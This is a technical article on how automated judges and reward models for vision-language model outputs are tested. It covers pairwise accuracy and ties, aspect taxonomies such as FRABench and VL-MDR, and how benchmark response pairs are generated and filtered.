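# Aspect taxonomies and pairwise datasets for evaluating multimodal model outputs

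## What a test of an automated judge consists of

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. It can caption a photograph, read a chart or answer a question about a street scene. People can say which of two answers is better, but they are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use another model, called a judge, to grade answers. A judge is called a reward model when its output is used to train a model or to select the best of several responses.

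To test an automated judge, researchers collect pairs of candidate responses to the same image and question. Someone records which response in each pair is better, and this verdict is called the preference label. The researchers then run the judge on the same pairs and count how often it agrees with the label. Some datasets have one overall label per pair. Others also label separate aspects, which are named qualities such as visual grounding or clarity, usually taken from an organised list called an aspect taxonomy.

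### Why matching a reference answer stopped working

Early tests of visual question answering needed no judge. The usual measure, VQA Accuracy, compares a model's answer with reference answers that people wrote, and gives credit only if the strings are identical. If the references all read "couch", the answer "sofa" gets no credit. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) showed that this and similar measures tend to miss correct answers. A looser variant accepts any answer that contains the reference, but it also accepts "that is not a couch". According to *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025), matching becomes impossible for long answers.

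Simple string overlap can still be useful for comparing whole systems. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, it correlated above 0.85 with human verdicts in such comparisons on text questions, because so many of the answers were names. On questions about images, the correlation fell to around 0.6 to 0.8.

The first remedy kept the reference answers but replaced the matching with a language model. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation* gave the model the question, the reference answers and the candidate answer, and asked it to rate the candidate's correctness. *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses this method, with a text-only model that marks answers correct or incorrect. Such a grader isn't given the image, so someone has to write down the right answer first. A request like "describe this painting" has no single right answer, so a judge for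 that kind of request works from the image itself and, in most of the datasets that follow, compares two responses.

### One item, taken apart

In an invented example, the image shows a parking sign that reads "2 hour parking, 8 am to 6 pm, Monday to Saturday". The question is "It's Sunday noon. How long can I park here?"

Response A describes the colour of the sign, the pole and the parked cars in four sentences, and explains only at the end that the two-hour limit does not apply on Sundays. Response B says in one crisp sentence that you can park for two hours, since the limit runs from 8 to 6 every day.

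Response B misreads the sign, so A is labeled better both overall and on visual grounding. But B is much clearer, so a judge that correctly picks A overall should pick B when asked only about clarity. A dataset with only overall labels can't be used to test whether it does.

### Scores, comparisons and rankings

In pointwise scoring, a judge reads one response and returns a number, say from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it reads two responses and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the instructions allow it. In ranking, it puts a batch of responses in order.

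*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of judge: scalar reward models, which have an extra output layer that emits a number, and generative reward models, which write a critique and a verdict. The image datasets mostly test the generative kind. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) notes that anyone can make a generative judge by prompting an existing vision-language model, and that few scalar reward models for images were public at the time.

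Two responses can be compared by scoring each and seeing which score is higher, but the scores are often tied. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that GPT-5, when asked for scores from 0 to 100, used only about 20 distinct values and tied 66.5% of pairs. Asking the same model directly which response was better recovered much of the information lost in the coarse scores. On 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference verdict had a winner, the model named a winner in 97.9% of cases and reached 78.5% accuracy.

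Direct comparison is not always the better format. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested two judges built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, one trained to score single responses and the other to compare two. The scoring judge was right on 52.9% of pairs and the comparing judge on 47.4%, although the comparing judge did better on reasoning questions.

### Pairwise accuracy, and what to do with ties

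Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs on which the judge's choice matches the preference label. Without ties there is nothing more to say. With ties there are several ways to count, and they can disagree about which judge is better. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, who worked on machine translation, proposed giving credit for a correctly predicted tie:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs with the same winner} + \text{pairs tied in both label and verdict}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

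Suppose people label 100 pairs, picking a winner in 70 and calling the other 30 ties. Judge P always names a winner, and on the 70 decided pairs it is right 56 times and wrong 14 times. On the same 70 pairs, Judge Q is right 45 times, wrong 10 times and declares a tie 15 times. On the 30 tied pairs, Judge Q correctly declares a tie 21 times.

| Pairs counted | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, with credit for correct ties | 56% | 66% |
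| The 70 with a labelled winner | 80% | 64% |
| Only those where label and judge both name a winner | 80% | 82% |

Judge Q is ahead on the first count, far behind on the second, and slightly ahead on the third, which excludes its 15 evasions.

Deutsch and colleagues argue for the first count because a measure that drops ties throws away information. In their English–German data, 53% of pairs had tied human scores. But the first count needs a baseline for comparison, since on the same data a dummy that declares every pair a tie scored 0.534 and the best real metric scored 0.605. Some judges almost never give two outputs exactly the same score. For these, Deutsch and colleagues treat any score gap below a threshold as a tie, and choose the threshold that maximises accuracy. In one case, Chinese–English, the threshold did not carry over from one year's data to the next, and they suspect this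 was because the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%.

Many image datasets remove ties before any judge runs. Yasunaga and colleagues dropped pairs when the majority of their annotators saw no difference, or when all three disagreed. Random guessing then scores 50%, and the best judges they tested reached 72%. That 72% isn't comparable to a figure from a dataset that kept its ties.

### Overall and macro-averaged accuracy

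A benchmark usually mixes several categories of question in unequal amounts. Overall accuracy counts every pair once, while macro-averaged accuracy is the unweighted mean of the accuracies within each category.

The benchmark of Li and colleagues has 749 pairs about hallucination (statements in a response that the image or the facts do not support), 318 about reasoning and 183 about general requests. Two of the judges they tested change places depending on the average:

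| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 34.5 | 58.2 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Molmo-72B | 33.9 | 42.3 | 54.9 | 44.1 | 43.7 |

Molmo-72B has the higher overall score because it is better on hallucination, where most of the pairs are, while GPT-4o-mini has the higher macro average because it is better on the other two categories. Both score below 50% because the benchmark deliberately collects pairs that small models get wrong. Li and colleagues recommend the macro average because the categories differ so much in size. But it gives one general pair about four times the weight of one hallucination pair, so a few bad labels in the smallest category distort the score more.

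### What pairs can teach about scores

Many reward models give each response a score, yet they learn from pairs. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$ (here the image and the question together) and turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

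Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded wins probable, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, A wins with probability 0.73, and the probability is the same if the rewards are 9 and 8. We can therefore infer from a 73% win rate that the gap is 1, but not whether both responses are good or both are terrible.

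*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. If all rewards for the parking question rose by 5 and all rewards for some chart question fell by 3, the model would fit the labels equally well. A reward of 4 on one image and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives a broader condition, that learned scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. Developers can impose a convention, such as shifting rewards to average zero on every prompt, as in earlier work that Rafailov and colleagues mention. But the rewards for a prompt with only bad responses will then average zero as well.

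The formula also cannot represent a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) addresses this for one training method. Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the reward gap, which the model does provide. A judge earns the same credit for a gap of 0.01 as for a gap of 5, as long as the right response gets the higher reward.

### MLLM-as-a-Judge, the starting point

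In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built what they describe as the first comprehensive benchmark of this kind for images. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, which here means much the same as a vision-language model.) They took 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 existing datasets, covering tasks such as captioning, mathematics, reading text in images and infographics. Six models wrote about 17,000 responses, which the team divided into three non-overlapping groups: one for scoring from 1 to 5, one for pairwise comparison with ties allowed, and one for ranking without ties. Six of the authors supplied the human labels, under instructions to ignore length, position and model names.

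GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, came out as the best of the eleven judges. Its results by format:

| Format | Match with human labels | Judgments that human reviewers accepted | Same verdict in more than half of six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | correlation 0.490 | 69.9% | 61.1% |
| Pairs | accuracy 0.636 with ties, 0.773 without | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Ranking | edit distance 0.361 (0 is identical) | 62.1% | 41.8% |

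Chen and colleagues conclude that models agree fairly well with people on pairs and noticeably worse on scores and rankings. The first column doesn't support that conclusion, because it mixes a correlation, an accuracy and an edit distance, which are in different units. The other two columns use one unit each and are consistent with the conclusion. However, the acceptance figures are probably too high, since it is easier to agree with a verdict one has just read than to reach it independently. Gemini, the other prominent judge in the study, gave nearly everything about 4 out of 5, which partly explains the weaker agreement on scores.

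Newer models have long since superseded GPT-4V and its contemporaries, so these numbers are out of date, but the test design is still in use. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) evaluates judges by scoring, comparison and ranking. The task is not trivial for newer models either. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) found that small general models of the Qwen3-VL family beat several older models trained specifically to judge, but accuracy on pairs of step-by-step solutions was still mostly between 50% and 70%.

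### Agreement, reasons and usefulness

All the measures so far quantify how much a judge agrees with people, either as the raw share of judgments that match or with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa.

A judge can agree with the labels for the wrong reason. In the parking example, a judge that always picks the longer response gets the overall label right without reading the sign. The 2024 benchmark gives reason to worry about this. When Chen and colleagues had answers padded without changing their intent, GPT-4V's scores rose by 0.6 points on average and Gemini's by 0.75. They also ran GPT-4V on a sample of pairs without the image. With ties excluded, it matched 86.8% of the labels from the text alone, compared with 87.8% when it also had a detailed written description of the image.

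Whether the judge is useful depends on the job. Picking the best of eight responses to one question requires a judge that can separate close candidates, but the absolute level of its scores doesn't matter. Filtering a dataset by a minimum score does depend on the absolute level, which pairwise comparisons alone do not determine. A judge used to compare two models over thousands of questions can be wrong quite often, provided its mistakes do not favour one of the models.

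## How quality aspects are collected and organised

An overall preference label records which response won but not why. In the parking example, Response A is better on visual grounding but worse on clarity. A labeller can record that only if someone has already defined these as two separate aspects. Some researchers draw up a fixed list of aspects and choose from it for each response pair, while others write new criteria for every question.

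### A tree built from earlier papers

In *UFEval*, Hong, Ying and colleagues (2025) describe FRABench, a dataset of 60,400 response pairs. By their count, it covers more aspects than any other dataset with aspect-level labels. They divided four types of task (writing text, answering questions about images, generating images, and generating text and images together) into 28 sub-tasks, such as image captioning, chart reasoning, image editing and visual story completion. The sub-tasks cover all six combinations of input (text, or text with an image) and output (text, an image, or both).

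For each sub-task, Hong and colleagues searched the literature for aspects earlier researchers had used, and copied the definitions where they found any. Where a paper named an aspect without defining it, they wrote a definition based on what the term means in practice. They found too few aspects for mixed text-and-image output, so they borrowed some from similar tasks. For example, they took engagingness from story generation and used it for visual story completion, since both involve telling a story. They ended up with 112 aspects.

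Hong and colleagues arranged the aspects in a tree with "overall" at the root and two main branches. Universal aspects, such as fluency for text and fidelity for images, describe the quality of the output whatever the task, and mostly depend on its form. Task-specific aspects depend on what the task asks for, such as accuracy in mathematical reasoning or engagingness in a story. Within the branches, Hong and colleagues reused hierarchies from six earlier papers. They placed the remaining aspects by reading the definitions, and attached any that fitted nowhere else directly to the root. The tree therefore reflects how researchers have sorted these terms, not data on how responses score, so neighbouring aspects may not receive similar scores.

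The total of 112 counts definitions rather than names, because the tree keeps two entries when two tasks use the same word in different senses. The training data cover 22 universal and 35 task-specific aspects, and the test on new sub-tasks covers 28 universal and 27 new task-specific ones. The paper describes the 28 universal aspects as already seen in training, which is impossible if the training data have only 22. The four numbers add up to exactly 112, so if the two sets of universal aspects overlap, the data contain fewer than 112 distinct aspects.

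Definitions from different papers can also mean the same thing in different words. For example, one might read "the response makes no claim that the image contradicts" and another "every statement matches what is visible". These share few words, but a response that fails one will nearly always fail the other.

### Choosing aspects for one question

Most of the 112 aspects are irrelevant to any given pair, so Hong and colleagues select a handful each time. In their worked example, the question asks about a picture of a cat next to a picture of an orange dog, but the image has no cat next to the dog. This false premise makes the question a good test of whether a model hallucinates, so they choose Context Inconsistency, which covers this kind of error, from the task-specific branch. They also add aspects from the text part of the universal branch because the output is text. The judge then writes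 feedback and picks the better response on each chosen aspect.

The parking question would work the same way. The selected aspects would include one about contradicting the sign, on which Response B loses, and one about prose quality, on which B probably wins.

Pairs in FRABench have an average of eight universal aspects and three task-specific ones. A plain average of the verdicts would therefore give the universal aspects nearly three quarters of the weight, and the correctness of the answer may count for little. The dataset has 325,000 labels, most of them from GPT-4o, or about 5.4 per pair. If both per-pair figures are correct, only about half of the selected aspects have a label.

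### Adding dimensions to existing preferences

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, worked in the opposite direction. They already had preference labels, and added a taxonomy afterwards to train a reward model called VL-MDR. They pooled about 414,200 samples from seven public datasets, three with labels from AI models and four with labels that people had mostly given or checked. Their taxonomy has seven capabilities, each with three dimensions:

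| Capability | Dimensions | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained perception | Attributes and celebrities, object location, object counting | 25.2% |
| Instance reasoning | Attributes of one object, comparisons, relations between objects | 25.1% |
| Logical reasoning | Diagrams, code and sequences, common sense | 16.7% |
| Coarse perception | Style and quality, scene and topic, emotion | 16.2% |
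| Safety and ethics | Harmful content, bias and fairness, privacy | 9.9% |
| Science and technology | Natural science, engineering, geography and earth science | 4.9% |
| Mathematics | Calculation, geometry, statistics | 2.1% |

Most of these are skills needed to answer a question, whereas FRABench's universal aspects are qualities of the output. The list omits clarity, conciseness and the ability to read text in an image. Response B makes a text-reading mistake in the parking example, which a labeller would have to classify under common sense or object attributes. The VL-MDR paper acknowledges that its list may miss criteria that matter in particular domains.

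Three large vision-language models annotated the samples. Each model selected the three most relevant dimensions for an image and question, and the developers kept these dimensions only when the models' selections matched. Each model then compared the two responses on those dimensions and gave an overall verdict. A sample stayed in the dataset only if all three overall verdicts matched the original label. About 321,300 samples, or 77.6%, met this condition.

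This filter removes many wrong labels, but it also removes pairs on which the original labeller was right and the models were wrong, which are valuable for training a better judge. The filter also checks only the overall verdict, so a pair could pass because three models agree on which response is better overall, even if they disagree about which one located the objects correctly.

The tags are also spread very unevenly across the 21 dimensions. Object location, attributes of one object, common sense, and scene and topic account for 56% of all tags. Code and sequences account for 0.1%, or roughly a thousand of the 964,000 tags.

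VL-MDR combines its dimensions with weights that depend on the question. From the image and question, $x$, it predicts which three dimensions are most relevant, and how much weight $\alpha_k$ each of them should get. It also gives the response $y$ a score $s_k$ on each dimension. The reward is the weighted sum

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k \in \text{top } 3} \alpha_k \, \sigma(s_k)$$

where the weights add up to 1 and $\sigma$ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. The weights are the same for both responses in a pair, so a response can't win by changing what counts.

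To find out whether the finer taxonomy helps, Chen and colleagues trained several versions on the same 200,000 samples. They tested them on VL-RewardBench, the 1,250-pair benchmark from the previous section:

| Version | Overall accuracy | Macro average |
|---|---|---|
| One score, no dimensions | 64.55 | 60.87 |
| 7 capabilities, with a preference label on each | 67.12 | 64.20 |
| 21 dimensions, without preference labels on them | 68.72 | 65.94 |
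| 21 dimensions with preference labels, all of them counted | 69.77 | 68.51 |
| 21 dimensions with preference labels, most relevant three counted | 70.81 | 69.96 |

Using more dimensions helped, but the preference labels on them accounted for only about a third of the gain in overall accuracy. The third version learned which dimensions matter for a question without being told which response won on each. It gained 4.2 points of overall accuracy over the single score, and adding the labels gained another 2.1, or about 26 of 1,250 pairs. The labels added more to the macro average, raising it by 4.0 points after a gain of 5.1 without them.

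### Criteria written for each question

A fixed list can't cover everything a user might care about. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) addressed this early on with *Prometheus-Vision*, a judge trained on 15,000 custom rubrics. Each rubric states a criterion and describes the kind of response that should receive each score from 1 to 5. The judge takes the rubric as input along with the response, so a developer can use a new criterion without retraining the judge.

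*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan et al., 2025) applies the same idea to pairs. Each item in its benchmark has a prompt, two responses, a criterion in free-form text and a label for which response is better by that criterion, with ties allowed. Three doctoral students in computer science wrote several criteria for each prompt, then each labelled every item independently. The benchmark has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks, including tasks with images, video, audio and 3D objects.

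Because the criterion is part of the item, the same two responses can appear twice with opposite labels. For the parking question, A is better on "gives the driver a correct answer" and B is better on "can be read at a glance from a moving car". A judge that ignores the criterion will pick the same response both times and get one of the items wrong.

This freedom led Jin and colleagues to discard more than a third of the items, 23% because the criterion was invalid and then another 15% because the labellers disagreed. The remaining criteria are also hard to aggregate. If a judge fails on 40 items with 40 different criteria, someone has to sort these into groups before anyone can see a pattern, and that again requires a taxonomy.

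For their training data, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o both responses and had it write the criterion as an instruction that favoured one of them. Three smaller models then checked that the label fitted. This guarantees a criterion that separates the two responses, but it also means that the criteria reflect differences that happened to exist between two model outputs. The human annotators instead started from the prompt and asked what a good response to it would need.

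Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, went furthest towards tailoring the criteria. In their method, ATOM, the judge first solves the problem itself and ties its reasoning to regions of the image. It then breaks the solution into small checks, each with a sub-question, an expected answer and a weight from 1 to 10. One of their examples is a textbook diagram of climate zones, with the question of what a boreal forest would become if it got warmer and much wetter. The judge wrote four checks:

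| What the check asks | Expected answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the solution start? | Boreal forest: subarctic, cold, moderately wet | 2 |
| In which direction does the climate change? | Warmer and wetter | 2 |
| Which zone results? | Temperate forest | 5 |
| Which choices can be ruled out, and why? | Tundra is colder; grassland and desert are drier | 1 |

The judge scores a response from 1 to 5 on each check, and the final score is the weighted average $\sum w_t s_t / \sum w_t$.

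The weights strongly affect what such a score means. Suppose one response consists only of the words "temperate forest", and the judge gives it 5 on the third check and 1 on the others. Its score is (2 + 2 + 25 + 1)/10 = 3. Another response gets every step right but names the wrong zone, so it scores 1 on the third check and 5 on the others. Its score is (10 + 10 + 5 + 5)/10, which is also 3. This tie may be acceptable to a researcher who wants to diagnose reasoning, but it won't be to a student who needs the answer.

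The weights had little effect on agreement with people. Xu and colleagues tested ATOM on more than 3,000 questions with five responses each, using six different models as the judge. Removing the weights lowered accuracy by between 0.1 and 2.2 points. Removing the division into checks lowered it by between 4.3 and 6.7 points, so most of the benefit came from checking the steps separately. The method depends on the judge's own solution, so a judge that misreads the image will write wrong expected answers and mark correct responses down.

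ATOM also builds a taxonomy, but only after writing the checks. The judge proposes a skill for each check, merges duplicates, drops vague or rare entries and arranges the rest under a few fixed headings such as perception and reasoning. The final tree has 52 leaves. To test it, Xu and colleagues assumed that checks in the same group should be about equally difficult, and measured how well the group predicts the result on a held-out check. The prediction error was 18.83 with the grouping and 20.40 without it. A hand-made taxonomy with 41 leaves did worse than no grouping, with an error of 22.00 compared with 20.88.

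The data-driven tree fits this dataset better, though it reduces the error by only about 8%. Equal difficulty is also a weak sign that two checks belong together, because counting objects and reading a label can be equally hard for a model and still be different skills.

### Whether aspects are separate in practice

Two aspects with different names may still produce the same verdict nearly every time. The clearest evidence comes from text. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model family that accepts images and audio. The preference data contain only text, and a text model, Qwen3-235B, rated about 6.2 million responses on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, with a separate request for each aspect. The correlations between the four scores still ranged from 0.838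 to 0.916.

We can work out how much the four scores have in common. Rescale each score so that its variance is 1, which makes the total variance of $n$ scores equal to $n$. If every pair of scores has correlation $r$, the sum of the scores has variance $n + n(n-1)r$. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{n}$ turns it into an axis of unit length, and the variance along this axis is $1+(n-1)r$. Its share of the total is

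$$\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

If four scores all correlate at 0.87, their first principal component explains 3.61/4, or about 90%, of their variance. Across the actual range of correlations, this share is between 88% and 94%. The four ratings are therefore close to a single rating of general quality, and about 10% of the variance reflects differences between the aspects.

Part of this overlap comes from the mix of models and prompts in the data. The responses came from 24 models with 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, and a very weak model is likely to be both unhelpful and untruthful. Some prompts are also harder than others on every aspect. On a different dataset, with about 60,800 prompts and 30 models, Xu and colleagues removed these effects by subtracting from each score the average for its prompt and the average for its model, then adding back the overall average. The correlations fell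 from 0.749–0.849 to 0.641–0.748. By the same calculation, the four scores still share about 77% of their variance, so the mix of models and prompts can't fully explain the overlap.

The rubrics for helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty overlap. The first two both cover whether the content is correct and free of fabrication, and the lowest honesty score is for responses that are confident and wrong. A response with an invented fact therefore loses points on all three.

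The judge may also fail to keep the aspects apart. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu and colleagues (2024) damaged texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular aspect. They found that language-model evaluators also changed their scores on aspects that the damage should not have affected. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers know which aspect they changed. The models they tested are old and the texts had no images, so the size of the effect may be quite different for current judges of image answers.

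For images, the evidence is less direct. Before filtering, each VL-MDR sample had verdicts on three dimensions. All three matched the overall verdict in 64.3% of samples, and two matched in another 26.1%. The developers take this as a sign that the annotations are reliable, but a judge that picked an overall winner first and copied that verdict to every dimension would match on all three in every sample. Many of the mismatches may also be ties rather than wins for the other response, since the judges called a tie in 18.3% of verdicts about object location and 44.7% of those about celebrities.

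Results from the judge trained on FRABench also suggest that aspects may overlap. Hong and colleagues tested it on image questions with aspects it had not seen in training. It matched 86.3% of GPT-4o's labels, compared with 69.1% for the same model before training, and its accuracy against human labels rose from 65.9% to 80.9%. The researchers had predicted this because they see aspects as connected, and they describe engagement, naturalness and creativity as closely linked. If a judge can learn a new aspect so easily from old ones, the new aspect was not very separate from them. Alternatively, the labels on every aspect may mostly follow overall quality, in which case the judge only needed to learn to assess that quality.

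Distinguishing between aspects can still be useful, because two responses can rank differently on two aspects even when the aspects' scores are strongly correlated. If the score differences between two responses are roughly normally distributed, two aspects with correlation $r$ have different winners in a fraction $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of pairs. This is about 16% of pairs for $r = 0.87$ and about a quarter for $r = 0.69$, which is near the average correlation after correcting for prompts and models. These figures are rough because real scores bunch together at the ends of the scale.

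The Apertus team found the aspects similar enough to drop three of them during one stage of training, and let a judge score helpfulness alone. To choose which one to keep, they ran the four rubrics on three text benchmarks. The averages are almost the same, but some of the subsets are not:

| Benchmark or subset | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, average | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| RewardBench 2, average | 76.1 | 75.9 |
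| RewardBench 2, Focus | 87.5 | 76.2 |
| RM-Bench, average | 79.3 | 81.6 |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 67.9 | 80.4 |

The Hard subset of RM-Bench tests whether a judge prefers substance over style. The truthfulness rubric beats the helpfulness rubric by 12.5 points on that subset but loses to it by 11.3 on the Focus subset of RewardBench 2. Xu and colleagues call scoring on one aspect a safe simplification. That seems right for a reward averaged over ordinary text prompts but wrong for a test of whether good style can mislead a judge, as in the parking example, where the wrong answer is the clearer one.

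### How many aspects to use

The designs differ in who writes the aspects and in whether the results can be added up across questions:

| Design | Source of the aspects | Aspects used on one item | Totals by aspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRABench | Earlier papers, arranged in one tree | About 11 of 112 | Yes |
| VL-MDR | A fixed list of 21 | 3 | Yes |
| Prometheus-Vision | Custom rubrics | 1 rubric at a time | Only after sorting the rubrics |
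| Omni-Reward | Annotators, for each prompt | 1 criterion | Only after sorting the criteria |
| ATOM | The judge, for each question | As many as the solution has steps | Yes, through the tree built afterwards |

Each additional aspect requires more labels. If three people compare 1,000 response pairs, they make 3,000 judgments for one overall verdict per pair, 12,000 for four aspects, and 63,000 for 21. All 112 aspects of FRABench would take 336,000 judgments, many of them meaningless because the aspect doesn't apply. Choosing relevant aspects for each pair avoids most of this labelling. FRABench has 325,000 labels, whereas labelling every aspect on every pair would have required almost 6.8 million. That was still too many for people to label, so GPT-4o wrote most of them.

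Using more aspects also makes the result for each one less precise. Suppose a team can afford 3,000 labels and wants to measure a judge that is right 70% of the time on every aspect. With four aspects, each gets 750 labels, and the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. With 21, each gets 143 labels, and the margin is about 7.5 points. With 112, each gets only 27 labels, and the margin is about 17 points, so a judge that is 70% accurate could easily score 55% on one aspect and 85% on another. The gap between the judge's best and worst aspects on such a list would be mostly noise.

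This favours using a few broad aspects, particularly for ranking judges or training a model on one combined reward. Broad aspects are also easier for labellers to remember and apply consistently. If the aspects correlate as strongly as the four in Apertus 1.5, splitting them further will hardly change the combined score.

Many narrow aspects are more useful for finding out what is wrong. A developer who learns that a judge is weak on visual grounding doesn't know whether it miscounts objects or misreads text, and these may need different training data. The VL-MDR experiment suggests that a finer taxonomy can also improve a reward model, even when each dimension gets fewer labels. However, a long list provides this detail only for aspects with enough examples, and VL-MDR has about a thousand tags for code and sequences in a training set of nearly a million.

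If aspects are arranged in a tree, labellers can work with narrow ones and researchers can pool the results one level up wherever the numbers are too small. VL-MDR's code questions would then count towards logical reasoning, which has 16.7% of the tags. However, after pooling, a judge that is very good at diagrams and very bad at code will look average on both. Other teams choose a moderate number of aspects instead, like the ten criteria of the Multi-Crit benchmark.

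Whichever list of aspects a team uses, a random sample of pairs is an inefficient way to test whether a judge can tell two aspects apart. If two aspects have a correlation of 0.87, both favour the same response in roughly 840 of 1,000 random pairs. A judge can get both verdicts right on those pairs from one general impression of quality, without attending to either definition. Only the remaining 160 or so require it to distinguish the two aspects.

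## How response pairs are generated and selected

Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the strongest judges of 2024, picked the better response in 67.2% of VL-RewardBench pairs. When Li and colleagues drew pairs at random from the same mix of tasks, the Gemini models they tested scored above 95%. A judge's accuracy therefore depends heavily on where the questions come from, who wrote the responses and which pairs the developers kept.

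### Images and questions

Most developers reuse questions from existing datasets. Li and colleagues took the general questions in VL-RewardBench from two collections. One of these, WildVision, contains questions from visitors to an online demo and records which answers they preferred. The hallucination pairs come from three datasets that already had preference labels. The reasoning questions come from MMMU-Pro, which contains college-level exam questions, and MathVerse, which contains maths problems. From MathVerse they took only versions that rely heavily on the image, since a judge might solve the others from the text alone.

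Yasunaga and colleagues used eleven datasets for Multimodal RewardBench, including image captions, exam questions, chart code, hateful memes and short visual questions. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to models that produce images as well as text. It draws on 21 sources, including tasks created for the benchmark, such as combining two or three pictures into one.

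Reused questions often come with a known answer, which reduces the work of labelling, but a judge's training data may include both the question and the answer. Li and colleagues chose recent datasets to reduce this risk, and Hu and colleagues used only test splits. Both precautions become less effective as newer judges are trained on newer data.

In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built the image part of their benchmark, MR2Bench, from real conversations on a site where people try out vision-language models. They summarised each user's question and its context into a prompt. These prompts are closer to what people ask, though summarising probably cleans up the vague wording that makes real requests hard.

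The four benchmarks differ in nearly every step that follows:

| Benchmark | Contents | Who wrote the responses | Main filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 pairs: 749 hallucination, 318 reasoning, 183 general | Existing datasets; three commercial models for reasoning | Keeps pairs that four small judges all got wrong, except in reasoning |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 pairs: 1,200 short visual questions, 1,096 maths and coding, 1,008 safety, 654 general preference, 630 knowledge, 623 general correctness | Six models; ready-made answers for short questions and some code | For knowledge and maths, drops questions that a model always or never gets right |
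| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 pairs: 1,000 each for image generation, image editing, mixed text and image, and reasoning | 23 models and agents | Drops pairs on which nine judges nearly all agree, except in reasoning |
| MR2Bench | Rankings for 240 image prompts and 495 video questions | 8 models for images, 19 for video | None for difficulty; four responses drawn at random |

The agents in the third row are language models that can run code and call image tools. Hu and colleagues added them because even strong image models often failed at the harder tasks, for instance by producing the wrong number of images. A response with a missing image is easy to reject, so better candidates also make the pairs harder to judge.

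### Two models or two samples of one

For captions and general instructions, Yasunaga and colleagues picked two of their six models at random and generated one response from each. For knowledge and maths questions, they picked one model, generated ten answers, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one so that the responses would differ in correctness rather than style.

Responses from two different models usually differ in length, formatting and tone as well as in quality. If one model is generally stronger, a judge can often pick the better response by recognising the style of a strong model, without checking the image. Two responses sampled from the same model share most of these stylistic traits and tend to be closer in quality.

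Hu and colleagues compared the accuracy of their judges on the two kinds of pair:

| Task | Gemini 3 Pro, same model | Gemini 3 Pro, different models | GPT-5, same model | GPT-5, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | 70.4 | 79.7 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Image editing | 71.0 | 79.3 | 71.7 | 76.2 |
| Mixed text and image | 72.8 | 82.0 | 69.4 | 82.1 |
| Reasoning | 78.7 | 79.8 | 68.4 | 70.8 |

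On the first three tasks, both judges do 4.5 to 12.7 points better when the responses come from different models. Hu and colleagues attribute this to larger differences in capability, but the figures would look the same if the judges were partly recognising styles.

The gap between same-model and different-model pairs nearly disappears on reasoning, and it reverses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 70.5% on same-model pairs and 65.4% on different-model pairs. Unlike the other pairs, each reasoning pair combines a correct response with one that has a wrong answer or seriously flawed reasoning, so even two responses from the same model differ greatly in quality.

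The overall score therefore depends on the mix of same-model and different-model pairs. Hu and colleagues report that 57.4% of pairs are same-model, but this figure seems to cover only the three generation tasks, since the accuracies imply a share of about a quarter for reasoning. If all the pairs in the mixed text-and-image task had come from different models, GPT-5 would have scored about 82% on that task instead of 74.4%.

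### Ready-made wrong answers

Some datasets construct rejected responses instead of collecting them from models answering the question. One of the hallucination datasets in VL-RewardBench, for example, creates them by adding errors to a correct image description. For the short visual questions in Multimodal RewardBench, the chosen response is the known answer and the rejected one is another option or a different number.

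A judge choosing between "3" and "4" as answers to a counting question can't compare their style, so it has to answer the question itself, with only two options. The best judges in the original test scored 87% on these pairs, but no more than 64% when finding the factual error in one of two long responses. Short answers make up 42% of the benchmark if we include the safety questions, so they raise a strong judge's overall score considerably.

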